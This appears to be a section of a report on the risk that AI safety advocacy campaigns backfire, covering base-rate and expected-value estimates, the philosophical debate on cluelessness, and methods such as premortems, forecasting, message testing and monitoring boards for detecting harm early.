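A reasonable starting rate is 16%, the lower of the two figures that allow for harms too small for trials to detect. An evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give this borrowed rate. Suppose it gets the same weight as evidence from ten AI safety efforts, of which 1.6 did harm. That discounts the 645 estimates in the crime-prevention reviews very heavily, because AI campaigns are very different from boot camps.

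Next come the eight AI safety efforts from 2023 to 2026. None clearly did harm, but it was too early to judge three of them. Suppose all three turn out badly. The estimate is then:

(1.6 + 3) / (10 + 8) = 4.6 / 18, or about 26%

Statisticians call this Bayesian updating. The starting rate is the prior, and the more cases it counts as, the less the new evidence changes the estimate. Here the method gives a 95% probability that the backfire rate is between roughly 9% and 47%. That range allows for the small number of cases but not for a bad choice of reference class or mistaken grades.

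The next table keeps the weight at ten cases but changes the starting rate and the number of efforts that did harm:

| Starting rate | None of the eight did harm | One did harm | Three did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 2% | 7% | 19% |
| 16% | 9% | 14% | 26% |
| 31% | 17% | 23% | 34% |
| 41% | 23% | 28% | 39% |

The estimate also depends on how much weight the 16% gets. If three efforts did harm, the estimate is 33% when the 16% counts as much as two cases, and 18% when it counts as much as 100.

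The estimate also depends on who grades the efforts. A grader who leaves out the three undecided efforts and accepts that none of the other five did harm gets 11%. A hostile grader might count the 2023 pause letter and Public First's election spending as harmful, along with the three undecided efforts, which gives 37%. The eight efforts also overlap, because the fights over state laws in California and New York involved many of the same companies and arguments. If the eight provide only as much information as four independent efforts, the estimate falls from 26% to 22%.

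All of these estimates are below 50%, partly because every starting rate was below 50%. Finding out how the three undecided efforts turned out would help a good deal. With a starting rate of 16%, the estimate is 17 percentage points higher if all three did harm than if none did. That difference is slightly larger than the effect of raising the starting rate from 3.4% to 31% when all three did harm.

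### How large a harm an effort can risk

Whether to go ahead also depends on how much good a success would do and how much harm a backfire would do. An effort breaks even when:

chance of success × size of gain = chance of backfire × size of harm

Suppose an effort has a 20% chance of success, a 5% chance of backfiring and a 75% chance of changing nothing. It breaks even if the harm from backfiring would be four times as large as the gain from success, since 20 / 5 = 4. A bolder effort with a 40% chance of success and a 30% chance of backfiring breaks even when the harm is only about 1.3 times the gain.

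The bolder effort can therefore be the worse choice even though it succeeds twice as often. If a success is worth 10 points and a backfire loses 20, the cautious effort has an expected value of 2 − 1 = +1 point, and the bolder one 4 − 6 = −2. If a backfire loses only 5 points, the bolder effort is better, with an expected value of 2.5 points compared with 1.75.

Campaigners rarely know how large these effects would be. A failed AI bill might delay a slightly better bill by a year, or it might lead to a hostile federal law that blocks every state from acting. Estimating which is more likely may be more useful than arguing whether the backfire rate is 15% or 25%.

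### Rare disasters and shared mistakes

A funder who supports many efforts can look successful for years while doing harm on average. Suppose each effort has a 50% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 100. Each effort's expected value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 points. But a funder who backs 20 of them has an 82% chance of seeing no 100-point loss, and will typically have about ten successes.

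The funder would need to back about 300 such efforts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. AI safety advocates have run far fewer major campaigns, so their record is very weak evidence of how often disasters this rare happen. Rare successes can also be missing from a short record, which is why some funders accept many failures in the hope of one enormous success.

Efforts can also backfire together. If ten efforts each have a 20% chance of backfiring and are independent, all ten will backfire only about once in ten million times. But suppose they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 15% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, they all backfire, and if it is right, each has a 6% chance of backfiring for some other reason. Each effort still has about a 20% chance of backfiring, and the expected number of backfires is still about two, but the chance of all ten backfiring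 is now 15%.

The arguments for a pause, strict licensing and chip export controls all depend partly on the assumption that slower AI development is safer. If delay mostly helps less careful developers catch up, all three policies could do harm at once. Funding ten groups that campaign for them therefore protects a funder much less than funding ten groups whose policies don't share an assumption.

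Backing efforts that rest on opposite assumptions gives more protection. Suppose one effort gains 10 points if delay helps and loses 8 if it doesn't, while another does the reverse. Spending all the money on doubling one effort leads to a gain of 20 or a loss of 16, which averages to a gain of 2 if both outcomes are equally likely. Splitting the money between the two efforts guarantees a gain of 2. But if the efforts mostly undo each other's work, that gain may disappear.

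### Lenman's drop in the ocean

All of these calculations require a sensible estimate of the probability of harm. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make one, at least when all of an act's consequences count, however distant.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected that many acts affect who is born, and those people's acts affect who is born later, so the effects spread without limit. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore only a tiny part of the total, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

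*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across a road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay will probably change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that distant effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects also won't cancel out exactly. If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail, the final score will typically be dozens of points from zero.

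Suppose helping the old lady does 1 point of good for certain, followed by 10,000 unpredictable effects that are each equally likely to add or subtract a point. The chance that helping her does good overall is only about 50.4%, but the expected value is still +1 because the unpredictable effects average out to zero. Odds barely better than even, like Karnofsky's, are therefore not a reason to do nothing.

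This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which two possibilities get the same probability if there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the books, the principle could put the chance of a red cover at one in two (red or not red) or at one in however many colours there are.

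Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule but thinks some narrower version must be right, because people sensibly use it for coin tosses and medical statistics. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, similarly argues that huge stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

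### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks there is a harder kind, complex cluelessness, in which people have real reasons to expect large indirect benefits and others to expect large indirect harms, but no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Foreign health programmes might also make citizens less likely to demand good healthcare from their own governments.

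The arguments for and against a larger population rest on different facts, so they are not symmetric and the principle of indifference cannot settle the question. Being unsure which argument is stronger is no reason to treat them as exactly equal.

A campaign to pause AI development raises the same problem. It could give safety researchers time they need, or it could let a less careful country take the lead, and there is evidence for each possibility. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that even the simple cases are therefore more troubling than she thinks.

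### Using a range of probabilities

Imprecise probabilities are one way to describe complex cluelessness. Someone might say that a campaign's chance of backfiring could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and that the evidence gives no reason to pick one figure in that range, instead of giving a single estimate such as 25%. Giving a range in this sense doesn't imply that the right answer is probably near the middle.

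Suppose the campaign has a 30% chance of gaining 10 points and would lose 10 if it backfired. With a 10% chance of backfiring, its expected value is 3 − 1 = +2. With a 50% chance, it is 3 − 5 = −2. If every estimate from 10% to 50% is reasonable, the campaign is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

The campaign is not exactly as good as doing nothing either. If two choices are equally good, adding a small benefit to one should make it the better choice. But adding half a point to the campaign only shifts its range to −1.5 to +2.5, which still includes both good and bad results.

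Greaves compares three rules for what to do in such a case. A liberal rule allows any choice unless some alternative is better on every acceptable set of probabilities, so it allows both campaigning and doing nothing. A restrictive rule forbids any choice that an alternative beats on even one set, so it forbids both. Under the third rule, there is no definite answer about which choices are allowed. Greaves thinks this rule best explains why people find such decisions uncomfortable, but she also takes seriously the simpler view that people should settle on one set of probabilities and act on it.

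The liberal rule is closely related to philosophers' maximality rule. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this rule is plausible but conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend, because indirect effects are so important and unpredictable.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) builds on this work. It is about impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time.

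DiGiovanni starts from a problem he calls unawareness, which goes beyond ordinary uncertainty about the future. Someone who rolls a die can list all six possible results, but someone trying to influence the whole future is more like a person who does not know how many faces the die has or what is on most of them. Unawareness covers consequences nobody has thought of and others that people can describe only vaguely, such as "humans settle other planets".

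DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument, breaks it into three claims:

- To prefer one act to another for impartial reasons, people must in some sense expect that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would give it a higher expected value.
- If people understand the consequences too vaguely, they have no grounds for expecting either act to come out ahead, or for expecting a tie.
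- People do understand the consequences that vaguely, for every pair of acts.

If all three are true, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any act over any other, including AI safety work over doing nothing.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out on average, because the ideas people have come up with are not a random sample of all the relevant ones. For example, people may notice the possibilities they find interesting and overlook duller ones that matter more. He does not claim to know which way this biases them. He thinks there is evidence pointing in several directions, which is different from having no evidence and does not justify assuming an exact balance.

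He also relies on past reversals, in which a new consideration made a project that had seemed good look harmful. For example, early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found AI companies. But *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* (2026), a question posted on an effective altruism forum, disputes that people were ever confident the warnings would do good. The poster guesses that most people who gave the warnings already thought doing so might cause harm. If so, this is a poor example of a reversal, though it still shows that well-informed people could not tell whether their work was helping.

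### Replies to DiGiovanni

Several critics object that the argument would also apply to ordinary decisions, because nobody can list all of their consequences either. Greaves had noticed a similar difficulty with decisions such as choosing a job, having a child or giving up caffeine. These involve strong, dissimilar reasons on both sides, yet most people choose without much distress and would think something was wrong with a person who could not. She concludes that either effective altruists worry too much or her account of what troubles them is incomplete.

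DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. People understand jobs and caffeine fairly well and have seen the results of many similar decisions, but nobody has seen how any decision affected the next million years. He would suspend judgement once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about filling in missing details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where that point lies. This seems a fair criticism, since a vague threshold cannot show that we should suspend judgement on every decision about the far future.

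Other critics point out that people often predict elections and wars better than chance without a complete theory of either. They argue that guesses about the far future may also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to choose between two acts. DiGiovanni answers that election forecasters get regular feedback, whereas nobody has ever checked a guess about the total consequences of an act.

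*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) suggests that people overlook consequences mainly because they have not had enough time to think through what they already know. On this view, they can estimate how much they are missing and keep thinking until the risk is acceptable. This approach works better for implications of known facts than for facts nobody has discovered.

Critics also attack the maximality rule for treating very different campaigns alike. Suppose the expected value of one campaign ranges from −1 to +99, and that of another from −99 to +1. Under the rule, neither is better or worse than doing nothing. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) proposes instead measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared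 with doing nothing, the first campaign scores 49 / 50 = 0.98 and the second scores −0.98.

This fits common sense much better, but DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can set the bounds of such ranges for the whole future. Adding the same background consequences to both options can also reverse the formula's result. Vinding thinks these faults are easier to accept than those of the maximality rule.

Elliott Thornley argued that we can rule out some choices even with imprecise probabilities. Suppose there are two acceptable sets of probabilities. Working at a careful AI company scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, campaigning for a pause scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. Neither of the first two options beats the compromise on both sets. But tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected score of 5 on both, so it is better than the compromise. If this reasoning works,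 at least one impartial preference is justified, so DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong.

Vinding and Thornley wrote their essays for a competition the EA Forum held during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which attracted 76 entries. Both essays were among those the judges discussed in detail, but *Results* (Aldred, 2026) reports that none significantly changed the judges' minds. One judge called Thornley's argument "really neat" but objected that an option can be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another, as working at an AI company might be. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on the same problem, so they were not neutral.

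### Two different questions

Whether a base rate is useful depends on which of two questions it is meant to answer. One is whether an effort will improve something measurable within a few years, such as how many AI companies report serious incidents. The other is whether it will make the whole future better.

Base rates help with the first question because a campaigner can use the results of similar campaigns to make a prediction, then check it. Unforeseen consequences still matter, as they did when Cabot's counsellors sent boys to summer camp, but a follow-up can reveal them. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified choices about local goals like these.

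They help much less with the second question, because no one knows how the whole future turned out for any past case. The 26% does not estimate how often AI safety efforts make the whole future worse, so multiplying it by billions of years of possible consequences would misuse it.

Preventing human extinction in the next few decades falls somewhere in between. Someone who only wants people alive today to survive doesn't need to compare the distant futures that trouble DiGiovanni, and can ignore most of his argument. But they still have no past cases in which a campaign changed the risk of extinction by a known amount. They can use the base rate to estimate how likely a campaign is to produce a worse law, but they have to judge separately how much that law would change the risk.

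DiGiovanni says that honesty and compassion can still guide impartial altruists who find his argument convincing. They could also respond by "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences they are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. He thinks this would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Philosophers disagree about how to decide which consequences to set aside, and different choices can lead to different recommendations.

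## Detecting harm early

A campaign with a one-in-four chance of backfiring is less dangerous if its organisers would notice the harm in time to stop. Public health researchers, businesses and medical regulators have developed ways to detect harm early. Some work best before an effort starts, when the plan is easy to change, and others while it is running.

### Writing down how an effort could do harm

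Before launching a programme, many organisations draw a logic model, a diagram of how their money and activities should produce the result they want. Bonell and colleagues recommend also drawing a "dark logic model" of how the same activities could do harm. Their example is the English youth programme that seemed to increase teenage pregnancy.

One way to build a dark logic model is to ask how people will respond to the rules they work under. The government gave the youth programme targets for recruiting and keeping teenagers, but paid less attention to whether staff followed the programme's design. Some sites filled their places with pupils whose schools made them attend instead of normal lessons. Those pupils may have felt that adults saw them as troublemakers, and behaved accordingly. The evaluators thought of this explanation only afterwards, so they had no data to test it.

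An AI campaign with a target of 100,000 signatures could backfire. Staff would collect signatures fastest from people who already agree with the campaign. If most of those people belong to one party, legislators in the other may decide that the campaign is against them.

Organisers can also compare their plan with similar efforts that worked or did harm. Unlike the English programme, CAS-Carrera, a successful American one, did not select teenagers for risky behaviour. Asking people who know the local situation can help too. The managers of the English sites might have told the evaluators that staff were very anxious about recruitment targets, and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to pay for their existing work.

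*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a trial of volunteer "alcohol health champions", used all of these methods to list possible harms. Such planning seems rare. Of the 43 study plans that Bonell and colleagues read, only one aimed to examine how a harm might come about.

Even a careful list of possible harms will miss some. In Bangladesh, new wells gave people an alternative to dirty surface water and reduced deaths from diarrhoea. But they also exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful amounts of arsenic, according to Stratil (2024).

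A premortem can bring out problems that people know about but are reluctant to mention. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the method. The leader tells the team to assume the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long planning meeting pointed out that the team's software would take hours to run on some of the military's laptops. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

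Klein says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study behind this figure only counted the reasons, without checking whether they were any good.

Later experiments are more encouraging. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan for a new torpedo fuse. The teams that used a premortem found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible. The teams had only 45 minutes, so a premortem is probably worth doing even though the evidence is thin.

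To find ways its campaign could backfire, an AI safety group should imagine that the campaign made AI more dangerous, not just that it failed. Imagining only that a bill died in committee, for example, would not be enough.

### Asking outsiders for forecasts

Organisers might also ask experienced people whether a plan will work, though experience seems to help very little, at least in politics. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 issues, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), highly experienced professionals did no better, although 91% of the professionals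 had helped to develop messages.

Averaging many people's forecasts is more accurate than relying on one. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to predict the effects of 15 ways of getting people to work harder at a task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* tested whether experts could tell which of two policies had worked better. The 161 pairs of policies came from seven large trials, including one in Sweden that tested small payments and safety information as ways to encourage vaccination. Individual experts chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 82% for groups of ten and 86% for groups of 30.

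Otis's experts may have done better than the political professionals because the policies differed more than the messages did. Individual experts were right only about half the time when they compared short messages encouraging people to wear masks. So forecasts are probably more useful for choosing between two kinds of campaign than between two slogans.

Forecasters tend to be too optimistic. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects and found that people overestimated effects on average. Subject experts were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found the same optimism among behavioural scientists.

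Organisers who overestimate the average effect of their campaigns can miss most of the risk of backfiring. Suppose one type of campaign raises support for a policy by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points. About 31% of these campaigns would lower support. An organiser who expected an average gain of four points, with the same standard deviation, would estimate only 2%.

Asking academics may help detect harm early. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* found that academics were better at predicting which programmes would perform worst, while people who ran such programmes were better at predicting which would perform best. Professional forecasters may add only a little. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the best forecasters seem to predict slightly better than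 subject experts.

Forecasts about backfire are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened without the campaign. One solution is to reward two separate panels for predicting each other's answers. The panels can't confer, so their best strategy is to work out what a careful forecaster would say.

### Testing messages on a random sample

An organisation can test its messages on a random sample before using them, like the election campaigns that Hewitt and colleagues studied. The difficulty is getting a sample large enough to detect harm.

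A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a share p of people support a policy without the message, and the message lowers support by d, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If half of people support the policy, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a 2-point fall takes about 9,800. To detect a 5-point fall among Republicans, who might be a third of the sample, the organisation would need about 4,700 people per group, or 1,570 if it surveyed only Republicans.

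Testing more messages produces more false alarms. If an organisation tests ten messages that have no effect, each against its own control group, there is a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly harmful. Dropping a harmless message does little harm, so these false alarms are not a serious problem. Choosing the top-scoring message is riskier, because its success may be luck. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, retested one message about two weeks later and found no significant effect.

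The same study shows why organisers should measure opinions instead of asking people how persuasive a message is. Participants had rated several of the messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message, but none consistently worked better.

Most tests also leave out opponents' replies. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* combined earlier experiments and found that evidence against a policy lowers support about as much as evidence in its favour raises it. An AI safety organisation could therefore add a third test group that sees its message followed by the best reply an AI company might make. If this group ends up less supportive than people who saw nothing, the message could backfire once it provokes such a reply.

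### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

Once an effort is running, somebody has to decide whether bad results justify stopping it. In many large medical trials, an independent monitoring board has this job. It reviews the results every few months or years and can recommend ending the trial.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, said in 2006 guidance that a board can have as few as three members. Most boards have doctors and at least one statistician. The FDA advises against appointing anyone who is running the trial, has a large financial interest in the result, or is known for strong views on the treatment. Usually only the board and the statistician who prepares its reports can compare the treatment group with the control group before the trial ends, because early results could influence how the researchers run the rest of the trial.

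The board compares rates of harm between the treatment and control groups rather than judging single events. People with diabetes often have heart attacks, so one heart attack in a trial of a diabetes drug is weak evidence about the drug. But if heart attacks are much more common in the treatment group than in the control group, the drug may be responsible. The board also looks for harms that nobody predicted.

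Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, because each one could produce a false alarm by chance. The statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that checking a trial's results ten times raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten checks requires a significance threshold of about 1% for each check.

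Boards that monitor clinical trials usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Under the plan for a trial of three drug treatments, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the board would consider stopping for harm at the first check if chance alone would produce such a bad result about once in 110 trials. To stop for benefit, it would need a result so good that chance alone would produce it about once in 130,000 trials.

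Instead of stopping a trial, a board can recommend a lower dose or exclude patients who seem to be at particular risk. A campaign could similarly drop a divisive spokesperson or stop advertising in one state.

An AI safety group could set up a small board of its own, perhaps with a pollster, a former legislative aide and a statistician who has no connection to the field. The group should also agree beforehand on who has the final say over stopping a campaign. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing plans for medical trials, asks researchers to name who will make the final decision to stop a trial. The board's job would be harder than a medical trial board's because most campaigns have no control group. If opposition grew, the board would have to judge whether the campaign was the cause.

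### Warning signs for an AI campaign

Organisers can use their dark logic model to choose what the board should watch. They should set a threshold for each warning sign before the campaign begins, because it is easy to explain away bad news afterwards. These four thresholds are illustrative:

| Warning sign | Threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Party gap in support | The gap is 10 points wider than at the start in any of four quarterly polls | About one year in ten by chance, and more often if the parties are drifting apart anyway |
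| Opponents' spending | Twice as much as at the same point before the last election | Likely whenever the AI industry grows quickly or is fighting over something else |
| Amendments that weaken a bill | The bill becomes weaker than the law that would probably have passed without the campaign | Likely if organisers overestimate that other law |
| Where trainees go to work | At least 10 of 50 are speeding up AI development two years later, when 5 would be normal | About one group in 40 by chance, and more often when AI companies are hiring heavily |

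The threshold for the party gap assumes that each poll covers 1,000 people, a third of them from each party. A wider gap is not always bad, so a board should check whether support fell in either party. Between 2023 and September 2026, for example, the gap in worry about AI ending humanity would have crossed the threshold even though conservatives' level of worry hardly changed.

Amendments that weaken a bill are also easy to misread as signs of failure. SB 53 was much weaker than the bill that California's governor had vetoed, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that weakened it. Advocates who gave up whenever a bill lost an important provision would have abandoned both campaigns, even though SB 53 was probably better than what California would have passed otherwise.

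The check on trainees would miss a lot of harm. If a programme doubled the share of trainees who went on to speed up AI, from 10% to 20%, a group of 50 would reach the threshold only about 56% of the time.

If each of the four signs has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 34% in a year and 72% over three years. A single alarm should therefore lead to a board review rather than an automatic halt.

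The review can start by calculating how likely the campaign is to backfire. Suppose 25 out of 100 campaigns like this one backfire, and a warning sign appears in 60% of those that backfire and 20% of those that don't. The sign will appear in 15 of the 25 campaigns that backfire and 15 of the other 75, so a campaign with the sign has a 50% chance of backfiring. Any sign that is three times as likely to appear when a campaign backfires as when it doesn't would raise a 25% chance to 50%, whatever the two percentages are.

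A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 75%, but only if the two were independent. An approaching election might both widen the party gap and raise opponents' spending, in which case the second sign would add little. The absence of a sign is also informative. In this example, a campaign without the first sign has a 10 / 70, or 14%, chance of backfiring.

### What monitoring misses

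Some harms appear long after any campaign would have stopped monitoring for them. Researchers did not find the damage from the Cambridge-Somerville programme until 30 years after it ended. An AI safety fellowship that tracked its graduates for two years would miss someone who joined a safety team and, five years later, moved to building more powerful models.

Backlash can also come before success. Campaigners who gave up after California's veto would have missed SB 53. The attacks on AI safety groups in autumn 2026 could come before either a federal law or years of hostility. A board could wait to act until a warning sign has lasted six months, which would prevent some false alarms but give any real harm longer to grow.

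People who run a programme also have reasons not to look for harm. They believe in the work, and they could lose their jobs or their next grant if they found harm. A funder can reduce this problem by paying for monitoring separately and promising not to punish an organisation for reporting bad results.

Harmful programmes may continue even after the harm is found. Bonell and colleagues point out that Scared Straight programmes remained in wide use after trials had repeatedly found them harmful.

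### Limiting harm that nobody notices

Because monitoring can fail, organisers may want protection that doesn't depend on it entirely. One option is to take small, reversible steps, such as starting a campaign in one state or a fellowship with ten people. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended changing society piece by piece and studying the unintended results along the way.

Taking small steps limits the damage, but someone still has to notice the harm before the next step. A pilot can also look safe because opponents ignore it. In Afghanistan, small projects run by American commanders reduced violence, while larger ones increased it. Some effects, such as a policy becoming associated with one party, are hard to reverse at any scale.

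Expiry clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, offer more protection because they work even if nobody notices any harm. But they can also end good laws. In 2004 the US Congress let a ten-year ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapse, but it has renewed a major foreign surveillance law several times. Renewal depends on political support as well as on how well the law works.

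Suppose a law has an 80% chance of doing one point of good a year and a 20% chance of doing three points of harm. Over 20 years, its expected value is 20 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 4 points. Now suppose the law expires after five years unless legislators renew it for another 15, which they would do 90% of the time if it was doing good and 40% of the time if it was doing harm. Its expected value rises to 8.2 points. But if they would renew a good law only half the time, the expected value falls to 3.4 points, which is worse than having no expiry clause.

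Expiry clauses pose a serious risk to AI safety laws, because the companies those laws burden would only have to block one renewal. They make more sense for a temporary pause in AI development, or for a rule that could become harmful as the technology changes.

When an action can't be undone, such as publishing a dangerous technique, small steps and expiry clauses don't help. The best protection is to consult other people first, which also reduces the unilateralist's curse. Otis's results suggest asking about ten people separately and averaging their answers. Some should come from outside AI safety. Consulting more people makes a leak more likely. Giving each of them a veto would block many good plans, so organisers should follow the group's overall judgement rather than that of its most cautious member.
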